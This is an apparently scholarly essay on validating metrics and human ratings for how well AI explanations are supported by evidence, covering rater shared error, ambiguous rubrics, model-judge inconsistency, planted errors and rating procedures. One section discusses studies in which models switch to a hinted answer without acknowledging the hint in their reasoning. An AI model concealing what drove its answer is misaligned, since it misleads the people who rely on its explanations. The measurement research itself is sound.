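If every rater accepts the unsupported sentence about the acquittals in the King explanation, a reliability estimate does not distinguish their shared mistake from a real property of the text.

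A simple model shows how rater error affects a comparison between two metrics. In the model, real differences in evidence support have a variance of 1, the raters' shared error has a variance of 0.5, and each rater's individual error has a variance of 1, all independent. One metric measures support exactly, and the other measures support plus the raters' shared error. The table shows each metric's expected correlation with the average human rating.

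| Raters per explanation | Apparent reliability of the average | Exact metric | Metric with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The metric that repeats the raters' mistake scores higher than the exact metric at every panel size, and its lead grows slightly as raters are added. The attenuation correction doesn't fix this, since in the top row it gives 0.82 for the exact metric and 1.00 for the worse one. The correction assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the metric's, but here the worse metric makes the same errors as the raters.

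In the story summaries that Subbiah and colleagues studied, the paid raters agreed closely with each other but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful ones. A metric that missed the same 25 would get a perfect score against their verdicts, while one that detected all 60 would agree with them on only 71 of the 96 summaries (74%), for a kappa of 0.51. Anyone who trusted the raters would count the other 25 as false alarms.

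Metrics can easily pick up such errors. When researchers rewrite a judge's prompt until its scores match human scores, they keep any change that improves the match, even one that reproduces the raters' mistakes. Choosing whichever of several metrics best matches human scores has the same effect, so averaging bias among raters would favour metrics that average. A model judge may also accept the sentence about the acquittals without any tuning, since its training text very likely covered the riots.

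Research on machine translation may already have this problem, because researchers usually judge a metric by how well it agrees with human assessments. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human annotators to the comparison and found that the annotators didn't consistently outperform the automatic metrics. The metrics may have become as good as people at judging translations, but the same result could appear if the human reference was noisy, or if the metrics had learned habits that the reference raters also had. Proietti and colleagues ask whether the field can still reliably measure improvements. If the reference contains errors, a better metric could score lower because it doesn't reproduce them.

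Neither side of the dispute addresses errors that raters share. Shin worries about ratings that vary, but raters who share an error give stable ratings. The psychologists' correction relies on reliability, which shared error raises.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rubric sometimes leaves room for two verdicts, and a careful rater might accept either, as with the interview speaker described as astonished. So far, we have assumed instead that each explanation has one right score, which raters miss by some amount.

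Guerdan and colleagues call such tasks indeterminate and trace a human rating back through three steps. A rater first has a set of answers that she would consider reasonable after careful thought. Carelessness may then add or remove an answer. Finally, if the form allows only one answer and she considers two reasonable, she has to pick. For a yes-or-no question without careless errors, this gives:

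share who answer "supported" = share who accept only "supported" + t × share who accept both

The probability that a rater who accepts both answers picks "supported" is t. Suppose that 40% of raters accept only "supported", 30% accept only "unsupported" and 30% accept both. If those who accept both all give the explanation the benefit of the doubt (t = 1), 70% of all raters answer "supported". If they all pick "unsupported" out of caution (t = 0), 40% do. The majority verdict changes from "supported" to "unsupported" even though no rater has changed their reading of the text.

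When raters must pick one answer, researchers can't tell how many of them found more than one answer reasonable. If 55% answer "supported", it could be that all of them accept only that answer and the other raters accept only theirs, or that 40% accept only "supported" and another 30% accept more than one answer, half of whom picked "supported". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, researchers can recover the underlying views only if the form has an option for every combination of answers that raters might find reasonable.

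Calibrating on inconsistent human ratings can lead a team to choose the wrong metric. Suppose a model judge matches people on which labels are reasonable for each explanation, but outputs "unsupported" whenever both labels are reasonable, while people usually choose "supported". The judge would lose marks on borderline explanations. Another judge that interprets the texts less accurately could score higher just because it favors the same label as people in those cases. In the simulations, the usual measures of agreement did not reliably identify the better judge when people and judges favored opposite labels.

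Guerdan and colleagues also tested five language models as judges of whether comments are toxic, using existing human ratings. The raters had to choose one answer, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many of the raters who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried different assumptions. In the paper's first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranked first on the standard measure, agreement with the majority label. The table compares it with another model, Mistral Small, by how often each would make the same filtering decision as people.

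| Assumed share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

At 30%, the standard choice does roughly a third worse than the alternative, but below 30% it does better, often much better. The ratings are therefore not enough to determine whether the usual method picked the wrong judge, because the answer depends on a share that nobody measured. Mistral Small's perfect score at 40% is also less impressive than it looks, since a judge that suppresses nearly everything could get it if people would suppress nearly everything too.

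Researchers can fix this by having raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "both are reasonable" option. They can then compare a metric with the share of raters who accept each answer. In the example with 30% undecided, 70% accept "supported" and 60% accept "unsupported", so a metric shouldn't lose marks for either verdict. Anyone who needs a single decision can still set a rule, such as rejecting an explanation if at least half of raters would accept "unsupported". The rule determines how much risk to accept, so it's better to choose it openly than to let it depend on how undecided raters happen to answer.

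Both sides of the dispute may misinterpret disagreement between raters. Correcting for attenuation treats it as noise around one true score, which may not exist. Shin treats it as a failure of the raters, although each rater might give the same answer for the same reason every time.

It isn't clear how often this happens with evidence support. Whether a comment is toxic seems more open to interpretation than whether a claim follows from a passage, and Elangovan and colleagues expect people to vary less on questions of inference. Yet in their data, all five raters gave the same answer on only 58% of the MNLI items. The disagreements on the other items must include both mistakes and reasonable differences, but one forced answer per person isn't enough to estimate how much of each there is.

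## Would automatic metrics or model judges make a better target?

Because human ratings are unstable, Shin proposes replacing them as the target with a metric whose rankings stay the same when its parts change. Stability is useful, but a metric can be stable because its errors are consistent. There should also be some evidence that its scores reflect how well the evidence supports the reasoning.

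### How Shin's score works

Shin calls the metric the Supported Faithfulness Score. As described earlier, it scores each atomic claim against the passages and averages the results:

claim score = highest value over all passages of (similarity × entailment)

explanation score = sum of claim scores / number of claims

GPT-4o splits the explanation into claims and leaves out remarks about method, which no passage could support. Entailment is 1 if the checking program's confidence reaches a threshold (normally 0.7) and 0 otherwise.

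The table applies this to the King explanation. The similarities are invented, but the entailments follow from the two passages.

| Atomic claim | Similarity to best passage | Entailed by one passage? | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two names refer to one event | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 |
| The riots took place in Los Angeles County | 0.85 | Yes | 0.85 |
| They took place in April and May 1992 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 |
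| Police officers stood trial for beating King | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| A jury acquitted them | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| The riots broke out after the acquittal | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| Los Angeles County is the most populous county | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 |
| The riots took place in the most populous county | 0.70 | No | 0 |

The total is 3.30, so the explanation scores 3.30 / 8, or 0.41. Deleting the sentence about the trial raises the score only to 3.30 / 5, or 0.66, even though a careful reader would then find nothing unsupported. Part of the shortfall comes from the last claim, which needs both passages. The rest comes from multiplying by similarity, which gives a near copy of a passage more credit than a sound restatement of it. In Shin's main experiment, direct answers about biomedical claims averaged 0.35. Without a human check, nobody can tell how much of that low score came from invented content and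 how much from rewording.

The metric also ignores some of the reasoning, because GPT-4o splits a claim like "X because Y" into X and Y. If an explanation said that the riots took place in Los Angeles County because it has the most inhabitants, the metric would count both halves as supported without checking the causal link between them, which a person judging the reasoning would object to.

Very short texts cause a different problem. In one form of debate that Shin tested, several copies of a model vote, and only a verdict of about 30 characters remains. These outputs scored 0.006, which is reasonable if the metric should measure how much supported reasoning a text contains. But a bare verdict contains no invented reasoning, so a rater asked to flag unsupported claims might well pass it. A metric tuned to such flags would therefore score these texts differently from a metric like Shin's,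 however reliable the raters were.

### How stable are its rankings?

Some of Shin's robustness tests are reassuring. Eight prompting methods ranked in nearly the same order whether claims were matched to passages by shared words, similarity in meaning, or entailment alone, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 1. Moving the entailment threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 didn't change the order. Longer explanations scored about the same as short ones.

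The test that Shin cites most often is weaker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each split the same 150 explanations into claims. The explanations came from three methods: direct answers, debate, and Shin's own procedure, in which the model keeps checking its claims against the evidence. The scores based on each model's claims ranked the three methods in the same order, for a rank correlation of 1. But three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so two random rankings would match one time in six.

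The two models' chance of agreeing by luck was higher than one in six. In the full experiment, direct answers scored 0.349, Shin's procedure 0.343 and debate 0.213. Debate scored so much lower that any sensible version of the metric should rank it last. The models then only had to agree on the order of the other two methods, whose scores are almost equal, and they would do so half the time by chance.

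The two models also produced different claims. Their claim sets overlapped by 0.49 on average, where 1 means identical sets, and the number of claims they found in each text correlated at only 0.57. Individual explanations may therefore have received quite different scores, but Shin doesn't report how well the two sets of scores matched text by text.

Shin compares the metric's rankings of methods with people's agreement on single explanations. Averaging over many explanations would make people look stable too. Suppose explanations from method A are truly 0.7 points better than those from method B on a 5-point scale, and a rater's scores have a random error of 1.5 points. If the explanations differ in no other way, the reliability of one rating is about 0.05, which is very low. But after rating 50 explanations from each method, this rater would put A ahead of B 99% of the time. Shin's raters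 may therefore have been able to rank methods well. A fair comparison would use averages for both people and the metric, or single explanations for both.

Shin also points out that 70% of paired explanations with the same verdict differed by more than 0.05 on the score, and concludes that the score captures something about the reasoning beyond the answer. That could be true, but random scores would pass the same test. Some of the statistics also need checking. The reported drop from direct answers to voting is 0.343, which is outside its printed 95% confidence interval of 0.193 to 0.222.

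Without the planned comparison with human ratings, the tests support the claim that the metric ranks clearly different methods in a stable order, but not that the order is right.

### Metrics also disagree

Metrics also disagree with each other, so if disagreement makes human ratings a poor target, it makes metrics a poor target too. Shin's metric and FActScore correlated at 0.61 overall but ranked debate and direct answers in opposite orders. This isn't too worrying, because one measures evidence support and the other measures truth. The more serious problem is that metrics meant to measure the same property also disagree.

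Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic ways of judging one aspect of causal faithfulness: whether a model that switches to a hinted answer acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint toward a wrong answer, and Young kept the 10,276 cases where the model switched to that answer. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The same search followed by a panel of three model judges found one in 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 69.7%.

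The gap was widest when the hint was somebody's opinion, such as a professor's. The search plus panel accepted 97% of these explanations and Claude accepted 54%, with a kappa of 0.06. The search plus panel accepted 883 explanations that Claude rejected, and rejected only two that Claude accepted. At those acceptance rates, kappa could hardly have been higher, so the disagreement is almost entirely about strictness. The two methods resemble H and L, Shin's harshest and most lenient raters, more than they resemble two careless raters.

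A typical disputed explanation mentions that the professor suggested B, then presents an analysis as also leading to B. The phrase search counts the mention, but Claude generally rejected such texts because they present the hint as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. But Claude's stricter reading seems better if causal faithfulness means reporting what produced the answer, because the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint.

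The choice of method also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models with the search plus panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which ranking people would support.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two standard tests for explanations that highlight parts of the input, can rank the same highlights in opposite orders. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer that the input states twice. Highlight A marks one of the two statements. The model is 85% confident when it sees only A, and deleting A lowers its confidence only to 80% because the other statement remains. Highlight B marks a key phrase in the question. The model is 50% confident when it sees only B,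 and deleting B lowers its confidence to 30%. A therefore scores better on sufficiency, which tests the highlight alone, while B scores better on comprehensiveness, which tests the input without the highlight.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify which changes to the input to try, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. Whoever uses the explanation has to justify those choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which by law must give the main reasons for the decision. This is a sensible way to choose a metric, but it means that switching to automatic scores doesn't remove human judgement from the target.

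A small study by Mohammadi (2026), *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, shows that a metric can work as designed and still be unsuitable for a task. Models answered three-part questions from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi hand-labelled 20 responses for whether they contained any unsupported claim. RAGAS, a widely used metric that measures the share of a response's statements that the reference material supports, matched 15 of the 20 labels. A model judge with instructions written for the task matched 19.

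The difference is larger than it looks because RAGAS gave every response less than full marks and so flagged all 20, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. Its kappa is 0, compared with about 0.87 for the other judge. This was partly because RAGAS treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, even though it was the correct response when the material didn't cover part of the question. But Mohammadi wrote the other judge's instructions and was the only labeller. That judge's 19 matches show that it could follow one person's rule, which is useful, but they don't show that other people would apply the same rule.

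### Model judges can disagree with themselves

A model judge's output is usually somewhat random, so it can score the same text differently on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three models on whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, running each model three times with the same prompt. The last three columns show accuracy against human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally as groups so that guessing scores 50%.

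| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, smaller version | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off the randomness in model judges should remove nearly all of the disagreement between runs, but it didn't make any of the judges match human labels more often. Taking the majority verdict of three runs did slightly better.

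Self-consistency also depended on the question. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent on coherence and on accuracy to the source, but all three models were inconsistent on fluency. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was only 0.27 to 0.56. These models are old by current standards. Haldar and Hockenmaier also point out that none of the benchmarks had the same person rate anything twice, so the study can't show that the models were less consistent than people.

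Averaging more runs reduces this scatter, as averaging more raters does. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 spacecraft mission plans five times each. A single run had a reliability of 0.75, and the five-run average had a reliability of 0.94. But averaging would not reduce an error about orbital mechanics that Gemini made in every run.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found this kind of steady error in 541,000 judgements by 21 models. Many judges with very consistent verdicts also had a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affected which one they preferred. A judge that always picked the first answer would be consistent, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the answers. The models' rankings as judges also changed by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one task may be a poor choice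 for another. None of the 21 models showed much preference for longer answers, which had been a concern about earlier judges.

Replacing the judge can change a study's conclusion. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Mohammadi found that one model handled 10 percentage points more question parts correctly than another. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the first model scored 2 points lower than the second, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Sonnet found unsupported additions in 56% of one model's answers to covered parts, compared with 25% for Haiku. Both judges had most trouble with answers that slightly overstated the material, such as a plain "no" where the material said "many job sites prohibit bots", and Mohammadi had trouble with these too. In one round of checks, Mohammadi and the judge disagreed on 12 of 30 parts. On review, five of these disagreements turned out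 to be Mohammadi's mistakes and three the judge's.

Evidence on languages is thinner, since the judge that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested in six languages gave almost every response the same verdict. A practical advantage of model judges is that one judge can score hundreds of explanations in two languages, several times each, without fatigue or memory of the first round. This would distinguish a language effect from ordinary variation in the judge's scores at little cost, although the result would apply to the judge, not to human readers.

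### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Model judges can agree without being independent. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four model judges scored 250 answers to questions about images and reached an alpha of 0.87. The sample contained equal numbers of answers from each part of the scale, which is good practice but also raises alpha. Two of the judges came from OpenAI and two from Google, so they probably shared some blind spots.

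In the same study, four people rated how appropriate one judge's verdicts were on a 5-point scale, but they didn't score the answers themselves, so their ratings don't show whether the judges were right. People who see a verdict first may go along with it, as some raters did when GPT-4 suggested faults in story summaries. To find out whether people and models agree, researchers need both to score the answers separately.

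Shin's theory is a reason to be careful with such panels. Shin argues that debate among copies of one model fails partly because a crowd is wise only when its members make independent errors, and copies of a model don't. Judges from the same company, or trained on much the same text, have a milder form of this problem. Shin's metric isn't fully independent either, because GPT-4o both wrote most of the explanations and split them into claims.

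Even separate human ratings can make a judge look better than it is. On MA-Bench, a benchmark with expert ratings, a model judge's agreement with the majority of the experts was 0.54, while agreement between individual experts was 0.43. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only the first measures agreement with a majority.

As a rough calculation, suppose there were three experts, each with a reliability of 0.43. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of all three together is 0.69. A fourth expert, no better than the others, should then correlate with the panel at √(0.43 × 0.69), or about 0.55, which is close to the judge's 0.54.

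Two statistical tests aim to compare models fairly with human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, and found across ten datasets that it sometimes can. This test suits studies in which the same people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in roughly half of the real-world comparisons.

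This is a better test than comparing 0.54 with 0.43, but weaknesses in the panel can let a poor model pass. If all the raters overlook the same fault, a model that also overlooks it will agree well with them. If the raters agree no better than chance, as Shin's did on the 1-to-5 scale, a model that picks scores at random can't lower their agreement and should pass.

### Planted errors

Another approach is to create faults deliberately, so that the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the finished text. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 model-written solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three model judges then looked for the fault, first with only the suspect step and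 the steps before it, then with the entire solution.

| Judge | Altered step flagged | Original step flagged | Altered solution flagged | Original solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most altered steps but rejected nearly three in ten good ones, a problem that Shin's 15-item comparison couldn't have revealed. On entire solutions, all three judges raised many false alarms. If 10% of solutions contained a fault, o4-mini would flag about 46% of all solutions, and only one in five of those flags would be correct. The judges named the exact faulty step in only 56–68% of the altered solutions. All three judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do much better.

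Human opinion still plays a small part in this key. The original solutions count as sound because annotators approved every step, so some of the "false alarms" could be real errors that the annotators missed. The labels on the altered steps are more reliable, although a language model wrote those steps and may occasionally have made a harmless change. All three judges caught 80% of them, which suggests that most were real faults.

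The second half of the benchmark is less independent of the judges it tests. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the reasoning's completeness from 0 to 4. Average ratings stayed around 3 even with 70% of those steps gone, which looks far too generous. But the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the full solution and was also one of the judges, so the score each deletion deserves is still a matter of opinion.

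Mittal and Arike use "causality" to mean that each step follows logically from earlier ones, so their test concerns the soundness of the reasoning, not causal faithfulness. Researchers could build a similar test for evidence support. They could change 1992 to 1993 in the King explanation, or keep the explanation and remove passage 2, so that no supplied passage supports the claim about the most populous county. A valid metric must give a lower score in both cases. Shin's metric probably would, but its score for the last claim wouldn't change when passage 2 is removed, because that claim already gets 0 with both passages present. None of Shin's robustness tests introduced a fault in this way.

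Planted faults can be used to test whether a metric detects faults of that kind without flagging sound text. They can't be used to settle whether a text in which one claim in eight is invented should score a 2 or a 4, or whether a reader may reasonably infer that an interview speaker is astonished. They may also be easier to find than natural faults. A changed step in a maths solution contradicts the unchanged steps after it, whereas the true but unsupported sentence about the acquittals doesn't contradict anything in the King explanation.

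### Known interventions

Researchers can test causal faithfulness by changing something the model sees and observing what happens to its answer. Readers can't grade this property from the text, so such an experiment is the closest thing to an answer key. In Young's study, each model answered without the hint and then switched to the hinted answer when the hint appeared. This is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, except in a few cases where the model might have changed its answer anyway.

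The experiment establishes only what influenced the answer. Someone still has to decide whether the explanation discloses that influence, and Young's three methods for deciding this differed by up to 43 percentage points. Clearer instructions would help. For example, a researcher could count an explanation only if it states that the hint was a reason for the answer, which would rule out a passing mention.

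Some interventions don't require anyone to read the explanation. When Zhao and colleagues planted a wrong number in the last sentence of a model's reasoning, they only had to check whether the model gave that number as its answer. This shows whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. A metric for causal faithfulness should give higher scores to models whose answers follow such changes.

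The same result would not help validate a metric of evidence support, because a model that repeats the planted number has followed its written reasoning faithfully even though the evidence contradicts that number.

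## Which rating procedures produce more consistent judgements?

Researchers can't settle every question about support with planted errors and interventions, so they will still need human ratings to check their metrics. How they collect those ratings affects how much raters agree, but a change that raises agreement doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

### Claim by claim or all at once

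*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential test of rating smaller units of text, collected ratings of 120 long summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one set of ratings, raters gave each summary a single score. In the other, raters marked each clause as faithful to the source or not, and the score was the share of faithful clauses. The table shows the standard deviation between raters of the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

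| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Much of this improvement could come from averaging over clauses. A summary of this length has perhaps 20 clauses. If raters tossed a coin for each clause, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with about 35 if they picked one of five whole-summary scores at random. The narrower spread therefore doesn't show that raters agreed about which clauses were faithful. It may also partly reflect the highlighted hints that clause raters saw in the source, or the fact that different people produced the two sets of story ratings. Averaging is still useful for getting a stable score to calibrate a metric, and both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

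Krishna and colleagues tested accuracy separately by planting wrong names and negations in 50 clauses and leaving another 50 unchanged. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. If each rater were right 93% of the time and made mistakes independently, kappa would be about 0.74, so there is no sign that the actual raters shared many errors. Highlighting the relevant source sentences didn't help, as accuracy was 92% and kappa fell slightly. But nobody rated whole summaries containing the same planted errors, so the test doesn't show that rating clause by clause is more accurate than rating whole summaries.

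In a better-controlled comparison, *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians rating each answer. Each physician alternated between rating some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. Rating sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness but lowered it on relevance.

| Judgement | Whole answer | Sentences, three levels | Sentences, combined into pass or fail |
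|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a rater can check one sentence's correctness against a reference, but needs the whole answer to judge relevance or notice a missing warning. That is plausible, but their statistic, Randolph's kappa, may exaggerate both the rise in agreement on correctness and the fall in agreement on relevance. It sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, even when most ratings fall in one option. The average correctness score was about 0.88 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. If those averages are close to the share of passes, physicians who passed texts at random at those rates would get kappas of about 0.68 and 0.90. The same calculation for relevance gives a fall from 0.62 to 0.40. Much of the change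 in agreement could therefore come from physicians passing more or fewer texts.

The study has only indirect evidence about accuracy. Answers written by doctors scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers, but 0.99 when they judged each sentence. Bologna and colleagues think that raters of whole answers marked these down for being short, which would make the sentence ratings fairer. But raters judging single sentences could also have missed real omissions.

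Each physician also rated six answers twice. On correctness, they gave the same verdict 97% of the time when rating whole answers and 86% when rating individual sentences, although different physicians agreed with each other more when rating sentences. With only six repeated answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Rating sentences took almost twice as long (460 seconds per answer, compared with 239), but rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results for about half the effort.

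Evidence support is like correctness in this respect, because a rater can check a single claim against a passage. Claim-by-claim rating is probably the better default, but it needs a separate question about whether the claims connect. Otherwise, raters could miss a faulty "because" between two claims, which Shin's metric also doesn't detect.

### Yes-or-no questions and scale points

Shin's English raters agreed more on the flag than on the 1-to-5 scale, but they were judging different things in the two formats. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people rated a model's output with a five-level rubric. The paper gives their kappa as 0.54 in one place and 0.45 in another. When the researchers merged the five levels into two, kappa was 0.68. The raters hadn't made any new judgements. Kappa rose because disagreements between merged levels no longer counted. Merging levels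 is fine if the metric only has to separate good from bad, but it discards any real information in the finer levels.

Yes-or-no questions can also make expert verdicts easier for software to match. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaces broad scoring of health advice with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Kappa between its automatic evaluator and a panel of six medical experts was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an existing evaluator. This improvement doesn't show that the experts agreed more with each other.

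*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) divides the judgement of an explanation into yes-or-no questions, with definitions and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. A rater first checks that the explanation states an action and a reason, then checks its language and content, and later whether it offers plausible evidence. Two human evaluators reached an agreement of 0.86 on the type of explanation, using a measure the researchers designed for this rubric. The study did not compare the rubric with a graded scale, and most explanations were of one type, which makes agreement easier. Raters also judged whether the evidence was plausible, not whether it supported the explanation.

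Changing the range of a scale seems to matter less. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in random order. The items included summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences. The reliability of the 12-person average was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales. A single rater's reliability would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

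These differences are small, and the 0 to 10 scale did worst even though it lies between the other two, so the results don't suggest that finer or coarser scales are generally better. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so someone scoring from 0 to 5 could give a 3.7. The study therefore tested the effect of different endpoints, not of how many choices raters had. It didn't measure which scale produced the most accurate scores.

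### Worked examples and practice rounds

A worked example for every score should help when raters interpret the scale differently. For the King explanation, the rubric could include a similar text with one unsupported sentence out of four, scored 2. Two raters who would otherwise give a 4 and a 1 would then have the same reference point. The right score for that example would still depend on the purpose of the ratings.

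A clean measurement of what such examples add is hard to find. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 native Korean speakers rated model responses from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5. They also had 30 minutes of training with examples. Two raters gave the same score 52% of the time, differed by one point 31% of the time, and differed by more about 17% of the time. They agreed most on the lowest score and least on the highest, even though they had a reference answer for the highest. The study had no untrained group, so the training and the reference answer may still have helped.

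Rewriting a vague rubric may do more to improve consistency. In *DETECT* (2025), a language model revised the criteria for rating simplified texts. Human raters then reached an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.32 in an earlier study that used the original criteria. However, the datasets differed in size, and the researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly. Other studies test revised rubrics partly or wholly on models. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) compares four model raters before and after a revision, while *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compares models' answers with a human annotator's. Such tests can reveal ambiguous wording, but people and models may find different parts of a rubric unclear.

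Small misunderstandings of a label can affect ratings. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, raters sometimes took "no regression" to mean that performance hadn't got worse, when it was supposed to mean that the original answer was already right. The researchers renamed the label "already correct". A practice round is an easy way to find such problems.

Discussion after a practice round can raise agreement for good or bad reasons. If two raters give the King explanation a 4 and a 2, then settle on a 3, they may only have compromised, or one may have deferred to a more confident colleague. If they instead add a rule that true background facts count as unsupported, other raters can apply it without having heard the discussion.

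To measure whether discussion makes two raters more consistent, researchers would have them separately judge new explanations before and after it. Agreement on the explanations they discussed is weak evidence that they would agree on others. Planting errors in some of the new explanations would also show whether the raters had become more accurate.

Researchers also have to decide what to change when a practice round produces disagreement. For *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models clarify scientific tasks, one expert scored five practice cases for which the researchers had already agreed on scores. Where the expert's scores differed, the researchers reworded the rubric and kept their own scores. This gave the expert a fixed standard during training, but it assumed that the researchers were right. The main study had only one rater, so it can't show whether the new wording would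 have helped two people agree.

### "Unclear" verdicts and adjudication

An "unclear" option lets raters avoid guessing, but its effect on agreement depends on how researchers count it. For example, two raters might judge 100 explanations and agree on 95% of the 80 easy ones and half of the 20 hard ones, which is 86% overall. If both mark every hard explanation "unclear" and the researchers exclude those, agreement rises to 95%, even though the raters judge the easy explanations the same way as before. If the researchers instead count "unclear" as a verdict, and each rater independently chooses it for half of the hard explanations and guesses on the rest, agreement falls to about 84%.

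Neither the German physicians who could abstain nor the expert in *SCICONVBENCH*, who flagged five of 80 cases as ambiguous, was compared with raters who lacked that option. The best argument for letting raters abstain or flag cases is validity, because a metric shouldn't lose marks for disagreeing with a guess. The form should separate "I can't judge this" from "both verdicts are reasonable", because the first calls for a better-qualified rater and the second for a clearer rule or for accepting both answers.

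Adjudication settles disagreements after rating, through discussion or a further judge. It leaves only one label per explanation, so calling the final labels perfectly consistent would be misleading. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* handles this well by reporting agreement from before adjudication and releasing the raw ratings and the three rules used to settle disagreements.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, recommends that experts rate alone before any discussion and that researchers then reconcile only selected cases. It explains the purpose of each step but doesn't report measurements of its effect. Reconciling only the disputed cases saves experts' time, but it can't correct errors that all the raters made. The paid raters in Subbiah and colleagues' study of story summaries, for example, missed many faults but rarely disagreed, so an adjudicator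 would have had few disputes to review. A random sample of unanimous verdicts should therefore go to the adjudicator too.

### Showing raters a model's verdict

Raters might work faster and overlook less if they start from a model's draft verdict. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this idea on evidence support, run for TREC, an annual series of shared tests of search technology. People judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in a model's answer. The judges worked from scratch on 22 topics, and on another 14 they saw GPT-4o's verdict and could change it.

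| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Human verdict matches GPT-4o's | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The increase to 72% measures agreement with GPT-4o, not between people. The topics also differed, so easier material could explain some of the increase. Even if the drafts caused all of it, the judges could have either read better or copied the drafts. Judges who accepted the draft without thinking on 37% of sentences, and judged the rest as before, would also match GPT-4o 72% of the time.

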